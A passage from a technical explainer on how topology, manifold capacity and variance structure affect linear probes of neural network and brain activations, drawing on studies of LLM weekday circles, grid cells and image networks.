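They then tested whether the models use the circle. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday, moved the activations to another day's place on the circle, and replaced the rest of each activation with its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as effectively as replacing the entire layer. GPT-2 also has the circle, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly.

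If a layer's activations for the weekdays form seven separate clusters around a circle, a continuous probe can decode the number of every day correctly, because its output can drop from 7 to 1 in the gap between Sunday and Monday. If activations filled that gap, the probe would be wrong for some of them, since a continuous output can't jump from 7 to 1.

Engels and colleagues first examined the gaps between days on the weekday circle by giving Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations moved slightly towards Sunday and Tuesday, respectively. They took this to suggest that the circle represents time continuously. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) disagree in *Spokes, not a Ring*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences with 22 different clock times on each of the seven days, and 99.8% of the variation between the hours lay outside the plane of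 the weekday circle. Within the plane, the time of day moved the activations by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as far as the time of day did.

Interventions gave the same result. When Gupta and colleagues pushed an activation halfway towards the next day, the hour the model predicted hardly changed. When they moved an early layer's activations around the circle in equal steps, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly between days. They also collected 49,678 excerpts of ordinary web text that end in the name of a day, and found that the activations formed seven clusters with empty space between them.

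This is good evidence against a continuous circle in the models they tested, and without a continuous circle there is no topological obstruction. A low linear score for the day number would then need another explanation, such as the geometry of the points. On seven evenly spaced points of a circle, the best linear probe predicts the numbers 1 to 7 with an $R^2$ of only 0.66, while a polynomial of degree 3 gets every number right. Someone who saw only the circular plot and the linear score could easily attribute the low score to topology by mistake.

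### Nested and linked classes

Categorical targets raise a different problem, because each class occupies its own region. In a layer with two activations, for example, class A might fill a disc and class B might form a ring around it. No straight line separates them. The centre of the disc is halfway between two opposite points of the ring, so a linear function that is positive at both points is also positive at the centre. Deforming the plane doesn't help, because the disc cannot get out without crossing the ring. Two linked rings pose the same problem in three dimensions.

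Adding one more dimension makes it possible to separate the shapes. If the layer has a third activation equal to $x^2 + y^2$, the ring lies higher than the disc, so a flat plane fits between them. The linked rings can be pulled apart in a fourth dimension.

A nonlinear probe doesn't even need the extra dimension. Let $d_A(h)$ be the distance from an activation vector $h$ to the nearest point of class A, and $d_B(h)$ the distance to class B. If there is a gap between the classes, the function

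$$\frac{d_A(h)}{d_A(h) + d_B(h)}$$

is continuous, equals 0 everywhere on A and equals 1 everywhere on B. It works for any number of nested, linked or scattered pieces. For separated classes, then, topology never rules out a continuous probe. It can rule out a linear one, or a layer that only deforms the space.

Researchers measure such shapes in real activations with persistent homology. They connect all pairs of activation vectors that are closer than some threshold, fill in the triangles and higher-dimensional shapes this creates, and count the separate pieces, loops and hollows (the Betti numbers). Then they raise the threshold and count again. A loop that persists over a wide range of thresholds is probably a real feature of the data, because accidental loops between a few points soon fill in as the threshold rises.

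*Topology of deep neural networks* (2020), by Naitzat and colleagues, made this method well known in machine learning. They tracked Betti numbers through the layers of networks that had learned to separate intertwined classes almost perfectly. In each of their three artificial datasets, one class consisted of nine separate pieces. The pieces were plain in the first dataset, each had a loop in the second, and each had a hollow in the third. The researchers found that the Betti numbers fell quickly in the early layers, and concluded that a network's main role is to change the topology of its data. *Topological Data Analysis for Neural Network Analysis* (2023), a survey, adds that narrow layers simplified the data faster than wide ones.

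Later work has weakened the conclusion. *A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) reproduced the rapid fall, but calculated the topology from the network's own function and found that it changed much more gradually. The early layers may twist the data so that loops only appear to be gone. This can easily happen at a fixed distance threshold, because two sides of a flattened loop count as connected when they are closer than the threshold.

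A layer actually changes topology when it maps different inputs to the same vector. *A rank decomposition for the topological classification of neural representations* (Beshkov and Einevoll, 2024) shows that ReLU layers can do this in regions where they set so many activations to zero that too few dimensions remain to keep all inputs distinct. In networks with random weights, such regions were common in narrow layers and rarer in wider ones, which fits the faster simplification of topology in narrow layers.

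However, a layer can lose information without changing the topology. Applying a ReLU to both activations of the circle $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ maps every angle between 180° and 270° to $(0, 0)$, so no decoder can distinguish those angles. The result is still a single closed loop, made of a quarter circle and two straight line segments, with the same Betti numbers.

Classes can have simple Betti numbers and still be hard to separate. If two classes form interlocking spirals, for example, each is a single piece without loops, but a linear probe can't separate them. Counting pieces and loops is therefore a poor substitute for running the probe.

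### Circles and doughnuts in the brain

Neuroscientists have also used topology to find out which variable a population of neurons represents before choosing what to decode. In *Decoding of neural data using cohomological feature extraction* (2018), Rybakken, Baas and Dunn took existing recordings of neurons in freely moving mice and treated the firing rates at each moment as one vector. They reduced the vectors to six dimensions, found the most persistent loop and assigned each vector an angle based on its position around that loop. The angle closely followed the direction of the mouse's head, although the method had never used the tracked direction. In 90 short periods of one recording, averaging about two seconds each, the decoded angle predicted the neurons' firing better than the tracked direction did.

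However, as Grande and Meilă (2026) point out in *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data*, a loop in neural activity could reflect head direction, movement direction or something unrelated. Their method compares each detected loop with candidate angles supplied by the researcher, so it can only find a variable that somebody has thought of. For a probing study, a persistent loop is still a good reason to code the matching target as a sine and a cosine.

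Grid cells, neurons that help animals keep track of where they are, are a harder case. Each one fires at many places that form a regular hexagonal pattern across the floor. Cells in the same group, called a module, share the pattern's spacing and orientation, so the module's activity repeats whenever the animal moves one full period in either of two directions. The animal's position within each period can be written as an angle, and the two angles together describe a torus, the surface of a doughnut.

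A probe that reads one moment of activity can't recover the animal's position, because many places produce the same activity. Suppose a straight track is four periods long and the animal is equally likely to be anywhere on it. The activity reveals the animal's position within a period but not which period it is in, so the best $R^2$ for any decoder is 1/16, or about 0.06. A linear probe on the sine and cosine of the position within the period gets 0.04. Both scores are low almost entirely because the activity doesn't identify the period.

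The missing information is in the sequence of moments. Yao and Yoon (2025), in *Topological Decoding of Grid Cell Activity via Path Lifting to Covering Spaces*, recover the path as follows:

1. Persistent cohomology, a close relative of persistent homology, confirms that the activity forms a torus, and yields two angles for every moment.
2. The two angles at the first moment become the starting point in a flat plane.
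3. At each later moment, the algorithm adds or subtracts full turns so that the new point lies as close as possible to the previous one. When an angle passes from 359° to 1°, for example, it becomes 361°.
4. The resulting path has the shape of the animal's real path, apart from an unknown shift, rotation and uniform stretching or slanting.

In simulations of an arena with one obstacle, the error over short stretches of the path was about 1.2% of the arena's size. With 111 real grid cells from a rat in a square box, the error averaged 9.5% over 20-second stretches, compared with 23.7% when Yao and Yoon paired mismatched stretches. The reconstruction of the full 21-minute session did not match the real path. One wrongly added turn displaces the rest of the reconstructed path, so such mistakes accumulate.

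These errors are measured after aligning the decoded path as closely as possible with the true one, so the method recovers how the animal moved but not where in the box it was. Even so, the result shows that activity with a low score for position can carry a good deal of information about movement, which an ordinary probe cannot use because it decodes each moment separately.

### The same topology at different distances

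Linear accessibility depends on geometry, meaning the distances and angles between activation vectors. Adding a third activation equal to $\cos 2\theta$ bends the circle $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$ out of its plane into the shape of a saddle's rim. The curve is still a closed loop, so $\theta$ has the same obstruction as before, and its linear $R^2$ is still 0.61. But the linear $R^2$ of $\cos 2\theta$ rises from 0 to 1.

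*The topology and geometry of neural representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) illustrates the difference between topology and geometry with a set of activation vectors in the shape of a figure 8. Folding the 8 changes many distances between the vectors but keeps both holes. Moving one strand very slightly at the crossing removes one of the holes but hardly changes the distances. A linear probe's score depends smoothly on the positions of the vectors, so the slight move would barely affect it, while the fold could change it a lot.

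For other purposes, topology keeps most of the useful information. Lin and Kriegeskorte tried to identify eight regions of the human visual system from their responses to 62 images in 24 people. A summary that kept little more than which responses were neighbours identified the regions about as well as one that kept all the distances between responses (the difference was not significant, P = 0.434). A test of this size could have missed a modest difference, and recognising a brain region is a different task from decoding a variable.

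Lin and Kriegeskorte explain the result by the noise in the responses. Moving two responses further apart makes no difference once they are perfectly distinguishable, and noise hides differences between very small distances, so only the distances in between matter. Likewise, whether a probe can distinguish two values of its target depends on how far apart their activations are relative to the scatter of activations for each value.

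## How the spread of activations around each value affects decoding

Pictures of a cup in the same place on a table produce different activation vectors in a layer, because the lighting, the background and the size of the cup vary. The vectors for each position form a cloud, or manifold, around their average. If the clouds are small compared with the distances between their centres, a linear probe can easily decode the cup's horizontal position. If they are large and extend in many directions, few weight vectors can give the right answer for every point in every cloud. Manifold capacity measures this as the largest number of clouds per activation dimension that a linear readout can separate.

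### Capacity for classes

The theory starts from clouds that have shrunk to single points. Chung (2017), in *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds*, recounts a theorem by Cover about $P$ points in $N$ dimensions, divided at random into two classes. If the points have no special alignment, the probability that a linear classifier without a constant term gets all of them right is

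$$2^{1-P}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1}\binom{P-1}{k}.$$

With 10 activations, this probability is 91% for 15 points, 50% for 20 and 3% for 30. It is always 50% at $P = 2N$, and the drop becomes sharper as $N$ grows. The capacity for single points is therefore 2 points per activation. Like shattering dimensionality, capacity concerns arbitrary divisions of the points, not one particular target.

Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, replaced the points with clouds, so that the classifier has to put every point of a cloud on the correct side. They assumed that the centres of the clouds and the directions in which the clouds extend are random and independent. Let $R$ be the radius of a cloud divided by the typical length of the vectors to the centres. For clouds that are line segments, the capacity $\alpha$ is given by

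$$\frac{1}{\alpha} = \frac12 + \frac{2}{\pi}\arctan R.$$

The derivation uses methods from statistical physics, but two cases are easy to check by hand. At $R = 1$, the two ends of a segment are as unrelated as any two random points, so separating $P$ segments is as hard as separating $2P$ points, and the capacity is 1. If the segments are infinitely long, the readout must not respond to position along any segment, because any response would put one end across the boundary. These $P$ constraints leave $N-P$ dimensions for separating the $P$ centres. The limit is two centres per dimension, so $P = 2(N-P)$ and the capacity is 2/3.

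The same reasoning works for infinitely large balls with $D$ dimensions, and at $R = 1$ the theory gives $2/(D+1)$:

| Dimensions of each cloud | Capacity at $R = 0$ | Capacity at $R = 1$ | Capacity at $R = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Once the clouds are this large, their dimension affects capacity more than their radius does. Increasing the radius of a ten-dimensional ball from $R = 1$ to infinity roughly halves the capacity, while increasing the dimension from one to ten at $R = 1$ cuts it by 82%.

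Small clouds can also make decoding harder if they have many dimensions. For large $D$, separating balls of radius $R$ in $D$ dimensions is about as hard as separating points that must stay at least $R\sqrt{D}$ from the boundary. With $R = 0.1$ and $D = 100$, the capacity is about 0.52, even though the cloud is very small in any single direction.

Real clouds are not balls, and their centres are usually correlated. Chung extended the theory to both cases and showed that the capacity for clouds of a general shape depends on their effective radius and effective dimension. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, she found that the layers changed the clouds in ways that increased capacity.

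### Capacity for continuous values

A position or a size has no two classes to separate. Slatton, Chou and Chung (2026), in *Linear Readout of Neural Manifolds with Continuous Variables*, therefore divide the variable's range into $P$ bins and treat the activation vectors in each bin as one cloud. Every cloud $\mu$ has a numerical label $y^\mu$, and a weight vector $w$ counts as a successful readout if

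$$|w \cdot x - y^\mu| \le \varepsilon$$

for every activation vector $x$ in every cloud. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is the largest error allowed. This is a stricter kind of requirement than a high $R^2$, which averages over errors, because one outlying vector is enough to violate it.

To measure capacity on real data, they project the activations onto a random subspace and check whether a successful readout still exists. The critical dimension $N_{\text{crit}}$ is the smallest number of dimensions at which one exists in at least half of the random projections, and

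$$\alpha = \frac{P}{N_{\text{crit}}}.$$

Suppose a researcher sorts 200 activation vectors into five bins by position and, separately, into five bins by size. If the capacity is 0.1 for position and 0.05 for size, the readout needs 50 random dimensions for position and 100 for size. By this measure, position is easier to decode, even if a probe on the full layer recovers both perfectly.

Slatton and colleagues interpret the critical dimension as the number of neurons a downstream reader needs. This holds for random mixtures of neurons but not for the best choice of direction, because whenever a linear readout $w$ exists, the single direction $w$ is enough. The critical dimension measures how much of the layer a reader needs when nobody has selected the useful directions.

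Repeating the projection many times would be slow, so they also derive a shortcut:

1. Find the set of all weight vectors that satisfy the tolerance condition in the full layer, and add all their positive multiples. The result is a cone.
2. Draw a random vector with independent standard normal entries and compute its squared distance to the nearest point of the cone.
3. Average over many draws. The average estimates $N_{\text{crit}}$.

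If only one weight vector works, the cone is a single ray and the average is $N - 1/2$, so the readout needs almost the whole layer. When more weight vectors work, the cone is wider and the distance is smaller. The proof guarantees an accurate estimate only for large layers. With 200 activations, the proof allows an error of 63 dimensions, but in a simulation of that size the estimate matched the projections almost perfectly.

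For artificial clouds, the theory gives the capacity without any data. If each cloud is a single random point and the tolerance is zero, the capacity is 1, because a linear function can map $N$ linearly independent vectors to any $N$ labels. Allowing errors of up to half the labels' standard deviation raises the capacity to about 1.17, and allowing errors of up to one standard deviation raises it to about 1.85.

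For spheres of $D$ dimensions at zero tolerance, the readout has to ignore all $D$ directions of every cloud, however small the clouds are. That leaves $N - PD$ dimensions for $P$ labels, so the capacity is $1/(D+1)$ whatever the radius. At any larger tolerance the radius matters as well. When there are many clouds, the capacity depends only on $D$ and two ratios, the equivalent tolerance and the equivalent radius:

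$$\varepsilon_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma\sqrt{1-\rho}}, \qquad R_{\text{equiv}} = \frac{R\sqrt{1-\gamma}}{r\sqrt{1-\psi}}.$$

Here $R$ is the radius itself, not yet divided by the length of the centre vectors. A higher equivalent tolerance raises the capacity and a larger equivalent radius lowers it, so the individual quantities have these effects:

| Symbol | Meaning | Effect of an increase on capacity |
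|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon$ | Largest error allowed | Raises it |
| $\sigma$ | Standard deviation of the labels | Lowers it |
| $\rho$ | Correlation between the labels of different clouds | Raises it |
| $R$ | Radius of each cloud | Lowers it |
| $\gamma$ | Correlation between the directions in which different clouds extend | Raises it |
| $r$ | Typical length of the vectors to the centres | Raises it |
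| $\psi$ | Correlation between the centres | Lowers it |

The correlations matter because what all the clouds share does not help distinguish them. If $\psi = 0.75$, the part of the centres that differs between clouds is half as long as the full vectors, so the clouds are effectively twice as large. If $\gamma = 0.75$, the clouds extend in similar directions, so a readout can ignore much of their spread at once, and the effective radius is halved.

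### Recordings from the visual system

Slatton and colleagues applied the method to existing recordings from macaques looking at pictures of objects on complex backgrounds. They divided the range of each target (size, horizontal position and vertical position) into five equal intervals, with 15 pictures per interval. Everything else about the picture could vary within an interval, including the background and the other two targets. For all three targets, the capacity was lowest in the raw pixels, higher in V4 (an intermediate visual area) and highest in the inferior temporal cortex (IT, a later area). An earlier study had found the same order by training linear decoders on the same recordings and testing them on held-out data.

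This agreement supports the method but doesn't show that it finds anything a probe would miss. The clouds were also small, with 15 vectors in each of the five. If these 75 vectors are linearly independent, a readout in 75 dimensions can fit any labels exactly, including meaningless ones. The capacity therefore can't fall below 5/75, or about 0.067, however badly the area represents the target. A capacity near this value isn't evidence of a signal, and a sensible comparison is the capacity after shuffling the pictures among the bins.

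The bin width also limits how small the tolerance can be. If each bin is labelled with its midpoint, a readout that returned the exact position would differ from the label by up to half a bin's width. A tolerance smaller than that would penalise the linear code that the probe is meant to detect.

### One layer, different clouds

The clouds of activations depend on the variable being decoded as well as on the layer. When a researcher groups the cup pictures by position, differences in size spread out each cloud. Grouping them by size instead means that differences in position spread out each cloud, while differences in size separate the centres. If moving the cup changes the activations a lot and resizing it changes them little, the clouds for position are small with distant centres, and the clouds for size are large with centres close together.

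Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Identifiability*, built a pair of artificial representations that isolate this effect. Two hidden quantities, $q_1$ and $q_2$, vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The representations are

$$A = (1.5\,q_1,\ 0.5\,q_2), \qquad B = (0.5\,q_1,\ 1.5\,q_2).$$

Both stretch one direction by 1.5 and shrink the other by half, so any measure of geometry that ignores the target gives them the same score. Neither loses any information. Jiao and colleagues fitted linear probes with 20,000 training examples and limited the length of the weight vector to 1. On 100,000 test examples, the mean squared errors correspond to these $R^2$ values:

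| Target | Representation A | Representation B |
|---|---|---|
| $q_1$ | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| $q_2$ | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| $(q_1 + q_2)/\sqrt{2}$ | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The top and bottom of the ranking swap between A and B, while the mixed target stays in the middle, because of how the points in the clouds are spread. In A, the points that share a value of $q_1$ form a segment of length 0.5, and the centres of these segments span 1.5. For $q_2$, the segments are 1.5 long and their centres span only 0.5.

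Without the limit on the weights, linear probes would recover all three targets perfectly from both representations. To recover $q_2$ from A, a probe has to multiply the second activation by 2, but the largest allowed weight is 1. It can therefore reproduce only half of every deviation from the average, which leaves a quarter of the variance unexplained. The experiment shows how the same geometry can make different targets easier for a restricted probe to decode, and the restriction matters because $q_2$ accounts for a small share of the variance in A.

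Jiao and colleagues found a similar reversal in three image networks with the same architecture, DeiT, DINO and MAE. They froze the networks and trained linear probes on photographs of indoor scenes. DeiT did better than MAE at labelling the objects in a scene, with a higher score of 0.340 compared with 0.311. MAE did better at estimating depth, with a relative error of 0.191 compared with 0.230. The reversal persisted with small MLP probes, although the combined gap shrank by about 30%. Because the two targets are scored on different scales, these results can be used to compare networks on each target, but not to compare the two targets within one network. The experiment also doesn't show that cloud geometry caused the reversal.

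### Capacity during step-by-step reasoning

The clouds for a target can also change while a language model writes its answer. In *Emergent Manifold Separability during Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Chun, Polo and Chung (2026) gave models nested logical expressions such as "(True and False) or (True xor True)". The main set had 256 expressions of 31 operations each, and the model had to solve them one operation at a time in a fixed format. Ministral 3 8B Reasoning, the main model, gave the correct final answer to 99.2% of them. When it had to answer immediately, its accuracy was 59%.

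Because the expressions had a fixed format, Chun and colleagues could compare activations at the same stage of the working across all of them. At each stage, they grouped the 256 activation vectors into two clouds by whether the result of a chosen operation was true or false. The capacity is therefore $2/N^*$, where $N^*$ is the number of random dimensions needed to separate the clouds. By Cover's theorem, 256 vectors with random labels need about 128 dimensions, so a capacity of about 0.016 would indicate no signal.

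In layer 20, the capacity for an operation rose sharply just before the model wrote its result, then fell almost to the random baseline. It rose again, to a lower peak, when a later operation required that result. But the accuracy of trained linear probes on the same result stayed above 90% while the model worked on the next two operations.

The ranking of targets within layer 20 depends on the stage of the reasoning and on whether they are ranked by capacity or by probe accuracy. While the model computes an operation, the operation's result and the two results used to compute it have high capacity. A ranking by probe accuracy would also put recently computed results near the top.

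Chun and colleagues also wrote 256 short descriptions of applicants, with details such as age, income and savings, and had the model check them against a set of criteria. The capacity for each criterion rose and fell in the same way as with the logical expressions. Two other language models showed the same pattern on the logical expressions, although one of them got only 78% of the final answers right.

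The capacity still rose when the model was told to write asterisks in place of the part of its working that repeated earlier results. This makes it more likely that the second peak has to do with the computation, rather than appearing only because the model was about to write those results down again.

Chun and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy measures whether the model retains a result, and that capacity measures whether the result is ready for use. The distinction is plausible, but low capacity doesn't establish that a result is unready. Capacity depends on how well random subspaces separate the two clouds of activations, while the next layer has trained weights that can pick out a particular direction, just as a trained probe can. A result may lose capacity because other activity has grown and spread out both clouds, even if the direction that separates them remains usable. Researchers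 could test this by lowering the capacity without removing the information, then checking whether the model's later steps become less accurate.

### Where random orientation misleads

Capacity can distinguish variables whose probes all score close to 100%, and it predicts which of them will become unreadable first if someone records only part of a layer or compresses it at random. The formulas also suggest reasons for the difference, such as large clouds or strongly correlated centres, but these explanations are only as reliable as the assumption that the clouds are randomly oriented.

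For a continuous variable, neighbouring positions usually produce similar activations, so the centres are rarely random and tend to follow a path in the order of the labels. If they lie on a straight line with even spacing, and each cloud is a single point, one dimension and a constant are enough to recover any number of positions exactly. The formula for random points allows only one position per dimension. The correlation $\psi$ can't correct for this because it is the same for every pair of centres, near or far.

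The clouds also tend to extend in the same directions. For example, a change of lighting may shift the activations in much the same way wherever the cup is. If 100 clouds each extend very far in 10 random directions, a readout has to ignore 1,000 directions, but only 10 if all the clouds extend in the same ones. The formula for spheres includes this effect through $\gamma$, but Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky's original theory does not.

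The formula for spheres also assumes that the directions within a cloud are unrelated to the directions between centres. Nuisance variation can violate this assumption badly. For example, a cup looks larger in a picture if it is bigger or closer to the camera. If a layer represents only apparent size, changes in distance move the activations along the same line as changes in true size, and the clouds overlap. If distance instead moved the activations at right angles to that line, a linear probe could ignore it, even if the clouds had the same radius, dimension and centres as before.

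The random-projection method avoids these errors because it uses the measured vectors in their actual arrangement, but it describes only those vectors. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky left open how well a readout fitted to a sample of each cloud would work on the rest of that cloud. A probe's held-out score measures this directly.

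## How much of the layer's variance the variable occupies

Jiao and colleagues' probes could not fully recover a noise-free variable because it changed the activations so little that recovering it required larger weights than the probes were allowed. In ordinary probing, ridge regression's penalty on large weights can have the same effect. The strength of this effect depends on the variable's share of the layer's variance.

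Researchers use principal components to describe how a layer's variance is spread over directions. The first component is the direction along which the activation vectors vary most, and each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. Each component is an eigenvector of the activations' covariance matrix, and its eigenvalue is the variance along it. A layer with 768 activations has 768 components, whose variances add up to the layer's total variance.

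### Two variables and one penalty

Suppose a layer contains two independent variables without noise. One moves the activations along the first component with a variance of 1, and the other moves them along the second with a variance of 0.01. A ridge probe trains on 1,000 examples with $\lambda = 100$, a penalty of 0.1 per example. For a variable whose direction has variance $v$, a probe with penalty $a$ per example predicts the variable's deviations from its average, multiplied by

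$$s = \frac{v}{v + a}.$$

The factor is 1/1.1, or 0.91, for the first variable and 0.01/0.11, or 0.09, for the second. The prediction misses a fraction $1-s$ of every deviation, so

$$R^2 = 1 - (1-s)^2,$$

which is 0.99 for the first variable and 0.17 for the second. Both are exactly linear functions of the activations. But to reproduce the second at full size, the probe would need a weight ten times as large, and because the penalty grows with the square of the weight, it would be 100 times as high.

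Several changes that add no information to the layer remove most of the difference:

| Set-up | $R^2$, first variable | $R^2$, second variable |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.99 | 0.17 |
| Ten times as many examples, same $\lambda$ | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Penalty 100 times smaller | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| All activations multiplied by 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Both directions rescaled to variance 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

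More examples help here because $\lambda$ stays the same while the summed error grows, so the penalty per example falls. Some software averages the error over the examples instead, in which case extra data would leave both factors unchanged.

The correlation between the second variable and its prediction is 1 throughout, because the prediction is a scaled-down copy of the variable. A correlation near 1 with a low $R^2$ is therefore a sign of shrinkage.

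Noise in the activations makes a low-variance variable harder to decode, and rescaling can't fix this because it enlarges the noise along with the signal. Suppose one variable has a variance of 1 along its direction, another has a variance of 0.01, and each direction also carries random noise with a variance of 0.01. The best possible $R^2$ is then 0.99 for the first variable but only 0.5 for the second. Refitting the probe with a range of penalties can show whether a low score comes from this noise or from the penalty shrinking the probe's weights. A smaller penalty raises the score if shrinkage is the cause, but can't raise it above 0.5 if noise is.

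### Few examples act like a penalty

A probe without any penalty also favours high-variance directions if it has few training examples. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, derived how strongly. Kernel regression predicts a target from the similarities between inputs, and a ridge probe is the special case in which the similarity is the dot product of two activation vectors. With $n$ examples, the average fitted probe multiplies the part of the target along component $i$ by

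$$s_i = \frac{n v_i}{n v_i + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \lambda + \sum_j \frac{\kappa v_j}{\kappa + n v_j}.$$

This is the ridge factor again, with $\kappa/n$ as the penalty per example. Even with $\lambda = 0$, $\kappa$ stays above zero when there are fewer examples than directions, because the directions that the data don't determine act as a penalty.

For example, take a noise-free layer with one direction of variance 1 and 1,000 directions of variance 0.01. The formula for the expected error, which includes the differences between one training set and the next, gives these scores for a probe with no penalty:

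| Training examples | $R^2$, target on the high-variance direction | $R^2$, target on one low-variance direction |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | −0.01 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| 500 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1,001 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher with 100 examples would find a steep hierarchy, and one with 1,001 would find a tie.

Most targets spread over many components, so Canatar and colleagues compute $C(k)$, the share of the target's variance that lies along the first $k$ components. They prove that if the labels contain no noise and one target has a higher $C(k)$ than another at every $k$, it has a lower relative error at every sample size. If the two curves cross, the order may change as examples are added. The part of a target that no linear function of the activations can capture acts as noise while the probe learns the rest, so a high degree can also slow the learning of the linear part.

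A test of the theory used handwritten digits and a kernel that describes a very wide two-layer network. Telling 0 from 1 took fewer examples than telling 8 from 9. The variances along the components were very similar for the two pairs, but $C(k)$ rose faster for 0 and 1. Since the two tasks used different images, this is only indirect evidence about several targets in one layer.

*Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) provides the more direct comparison, between two targets learned from the same neurons. It used recordings of about 20,000 neurons in the visual cortex of a mouse looking at striped patterns. Both targets divided the orientations of the stripes into two classes, but as the stripes turned, the class changed only a few times in one target and often in the other. Readouts learned the slowly changing target with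 lower error at every sample size, as the theory predicted from the leading components.

Bordelon and Pehlevan also reversed the order of difficulty in a simulation. With 12 training examples, a readout from neurons with smooth response curves fitted a slowly varying target almost perfectly and failed on a rapidly varying one. A readout from neurons with rapidly varying responses did the opposite. With 120 examples, readouts from both populations fitted both targets perfectly, so the difference at 12 examples came from the interaction between variance and the amount of data, not from information missing from the responses.

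Real recordings and networks contain noise, so researchers can't drop the penalty. If the labels are noisy, the error of an unpenalised probe rises to a sharp peak when the number of examples equals the number of directions, because the probe then fits the noise exactly. Canatar and colleagues find that when all directions have equal variance, the best penalty grows in proportion to the noise variance.

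### Why random layers can be readable

Given enough data and a small enough penalty, a linear probe can read a variable with a tiny share of the variance. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, argue that this makes a high probe score weak evidence about how a network organises its activations. In a wide enough layer, even random weights make almost any smooth variable linearly decodable. The argument runs as follows:

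1. Let each activation be a random function of the input, such as a cosine with a random frequency and phase, and let $B$ be the largest size it can have.
2. A smooth target equals a weighted average of all the infinitely many functions that could have been drawn. Let $S^2$ be the average squared weight, which is larger for less smooth targets.
3. A layer with $d$ activations contains a random sample of $d$ such functions. Averaging the sample with the same weights estimates the target, just as an opinion poll estimates the average of a population.
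4. The expected squared error of this estimate is at most $B^2S^2/d$, so doubling the width of the layer halves the bound.

The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them if there are few examples or the regularization penalty is strong.

### Predicting the activations from the variables

To find out whether a set of variables dominates a layer or merely can be read from it, Kutluozen and colleagues also run the regression backwards. Reverse predictivity is the share of the layer's total variance that a linear function of the variables explains:

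$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\lVert h - \bar{h}\rVert^2},$$

where $\hat{h}(z)$ is the best linear prediction of the activations from the variables $z$. *Beyond Decodability* proposed a similar change of direction. Kutluozen and colleagues add a ceiling. A linear function of $r$ independent variables can move the activations in at most $r$ dimensions, so it can't explain more variance than the first $r$ principal components contain:

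$$R^2_{\text{rev}} \le C_r = \frac{v_1 + \dots + v_r}{v_1 + \dots + v_d}.$$

To compute their other measure, spectral concentration, they rescale the first $r$ components to equal variance and find what share of the result is linear in the variables.

For example, two variables might each occupy a direction with variance 1, in a layer whose other 98 directions are unrelated to them and have variance 4 each. A linear probe recovers both variables perfectly, but reverse predictivity is only 2/394, or about 0.005. The ceiling is four times as high, at 8/394. Spectral concentration is zero because the two leading components contain neither variable.

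The measures were first tested on a simulation with two variables. A fixed set of 256 random cosines turned each pair of values into an input for a small network with up to 1,024 activations. With untrained weights, the probe's $R^2$ rose with the number of activations and was close to 1 by about 100. The network was then trained to output the two variables through a linear readout, with and without weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small. At 1,024 activations, the probe's $R^2$ was 1.000 for the untrained network and both trained ones. Reverse predictivity was 0.99 with weight decay, 0.78 without it and about 0.2 for the untrained network.

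The researchers had expected weight decay to have this effect, because a readout needs large weights to recover a variable from a low-variance direction. In the ridge example the activations are fixed, so the penalty shrinks the prediction. When training can also change the activations, it can reduce the penalty by increasing the variance of the variables relative to everything else. The result fits this explanation, but weight decay applied to all of the network's weights, not just the readout's, so the experiment doesn't show that the readout was responsible.

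Spectral concentration was less reliable because a wide layer can have a fairly high value without training. In the untrained network, it rose from 0.16 at a width of 4 to 0.71 at a width of 1,024.

### People and animals in SVG-World

Kutluozen and colleagues then built SVG-World, a set of computer-drawn scenes in which four people and two smaller animals stand at random positions. There are 10,000 scenes in each of two visual styles. They probed DINOv3, an image network trained on photographs without labels, for the twelve position coordinates. One set of probes read the vector that summarises the whole picture, and another read the average of the vectors for its patches. Both kinds of vector have 768 activations. With the ridge penalty fixed at 1, the average $R^2$ was:

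| Vector and weights | People | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Summary vector, pretrained | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| Summary vector, untrained | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Patch average, pretrained | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| Patch average, untrained | 0.34 | 0.10 |

In the untrained network, probes recovered the people's positions much better than the animals'. Pretraining nearly closed this gap in the summary vector and reversed it in the patch average.

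The fixed penalty exaggerated the contribution of pretraining. The untrained networks' activations had 14 to 29 times less total variance, so the same penalty shrank their predictions far more, as in the ridge example. When the researchers chose each penalty by cross-validation, which tries several values on held-back parts of the training data, the untrained summary vector's average over all twelve coordinates rose from 0.33 to 0.66, while the pretrained average rose only from 0.88 to 0.91. The fixed penalty therefore accounted for more than half of the original difference between the networks. According to the paper, the untrained network still did worse on the animals, so the scale of the activations doesn't explain the whole difference.

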